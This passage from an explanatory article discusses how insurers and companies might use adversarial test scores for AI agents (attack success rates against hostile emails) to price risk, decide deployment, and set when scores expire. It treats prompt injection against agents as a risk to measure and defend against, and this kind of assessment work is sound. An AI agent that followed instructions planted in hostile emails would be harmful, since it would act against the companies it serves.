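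No published evidence seems to link AIUC-1 results to premiums or claims. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he hasn't seen such a link publicly demonstrated for any AI test. An insurer would have to show that a test result correlates with how often losses occur, connect this to how large they are, and model both across all its policies. This could take years because AI liability claims are still sparse. Meanwhile, much of the market sells ordinary technology cover with an AI clause added, and sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims.

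Gallagher Re considers current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting, according to Global Reinsurance. Most of them score an AI model's capability on fixed tasks, but an insurer needs to know how the model fails in use. Adversarial tests reveal more about these failures, but they don't show how often customers' agents will be attacked.

AIUC also treats the pricing problem as unsolved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which it wrote with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, lists incident data and pricing among eight things the industry has to build. The report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that some people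 in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Proeve proposes an independent body between insurers and customers, like a credit rating agency. Zeltser cites credit ratings as a cautionary example, so it matters who would pay such a body. It would be more credible if insurers funded it jointly and published how insurance claims for certified agents compared with those for similar uncertified agents.

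### From a score to a decision

A company deciding whether to use an agent can estimate the yearly loss from three numbers:

cautious expected loss = upper end of the ASR interval × hostile inputs per year × loss per success

Using the upper end protects the company from approving an agent because a small test happened to go well. The company deploys the agent only if this loss is smaller than the agent's yearly benefit.

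Suppose a company is deciding whether to let the agent from the discounted update handle its supplier emails. The company expects 50 hostile emails a year, a successful attack would cost $20,000, and the agent would save $60,000 a year.

| ASR data used | Upper end | Cautious expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results at a weight of 1/4 | 4.9% | $49,000 | Deploy |
| New results only | 9.8% | $98,000 | Don't deploy |

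Because the decision depends on how much weight the old results get, the company has a good reason to run more tests. If it made 300 more attempts on the new version and five succeeded, the total would be 9 successes in 400 attempts. The upper end would fall to 4.2% and the cautious loss to $42,000, so the company could deploy the agent without relying on the old results.

The company could also reduce the loss per successful attack by requiring human approval for large payments. If a successful attack then cost only $5,000, the loss based on the new results alone would be $24,500. AIUC suggests recording the largest transaction an agent can make, how quickly it can make transactions, and how long staff need to detect and reverse a mistake. These figures help a company estimate the worst loss from one successful attack.

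The number of hostile inputs is usually the weakest estimate, because few organisations record them. The company can instead work out the number at which its decision would change. With the new results alone, that number is $60,000 / (9.8% × $20,000), or about 31 hostile emails a year. If the company is confident that it will receive fewer than that, it can deploy the agent without knowing the exact number.

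The upper end accounts for sampling error but not for attackers better than the one in the test, so a company that expects such attackers should use a higher rate. Multiplying by the number of emails assumes that each email resembles a test attempt. If the test attacker had 50 tries at each goal and the ASR is the share of goals achieved, the company should multiply it by the number of comparable campaigns rather than emails.

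If one successful attack could bankrupt the company, the company should remove the permission that makes such a loss possible, however good the agent's score is. Even at an attack success rate of 0.1%, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of 50 independent hostile emails succeeds.

### When a score should expire

A score should have an expiry date and a list of events that make it expire sooner. AIUC-1's three-month interval is a sensible starting point for an agent that can move money or send out confidential data. The security organisation HITRUST asks for an assessment before a new model or significantly changed infrastructure goes into use, and at least once a year after that. Because attackers keep developing new methods, a one-year limit suits agents that can do little damage.

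Before that date, the score should expire in full or in part under these conditions:

- **The model changes.** The whole score expires, and the old results count only at a discount. Providers may update a model without announcing it, so the operator should run a few anchor attacks every week and retest if the results shift.
- **The instructions, tools, permissions, memory or safeguards change.** The results expire for every goal that the change could affect. If nobody can say which goals those are, the whole score expires.
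- **A new kind of attack works on a similar agent.** The score no longer covers the attackers the operator faces, even though the agent is the same.
- **An attack succeeds in use, or nearly does.** The operator should suspend the score for that goal until testers have reproduced the attack and included it in the test.
- **The agent's use changes.** If a company moves an agent from internal documents to public email, the ASR may still be correct for each attempt, but the company has to redo the decision with the new number of hostile inputs and the new loss per success.
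- **Someone finds a fault in the test.** If the judge was missing successes, every score that relied on it expires, including those of agents that haven't changed.
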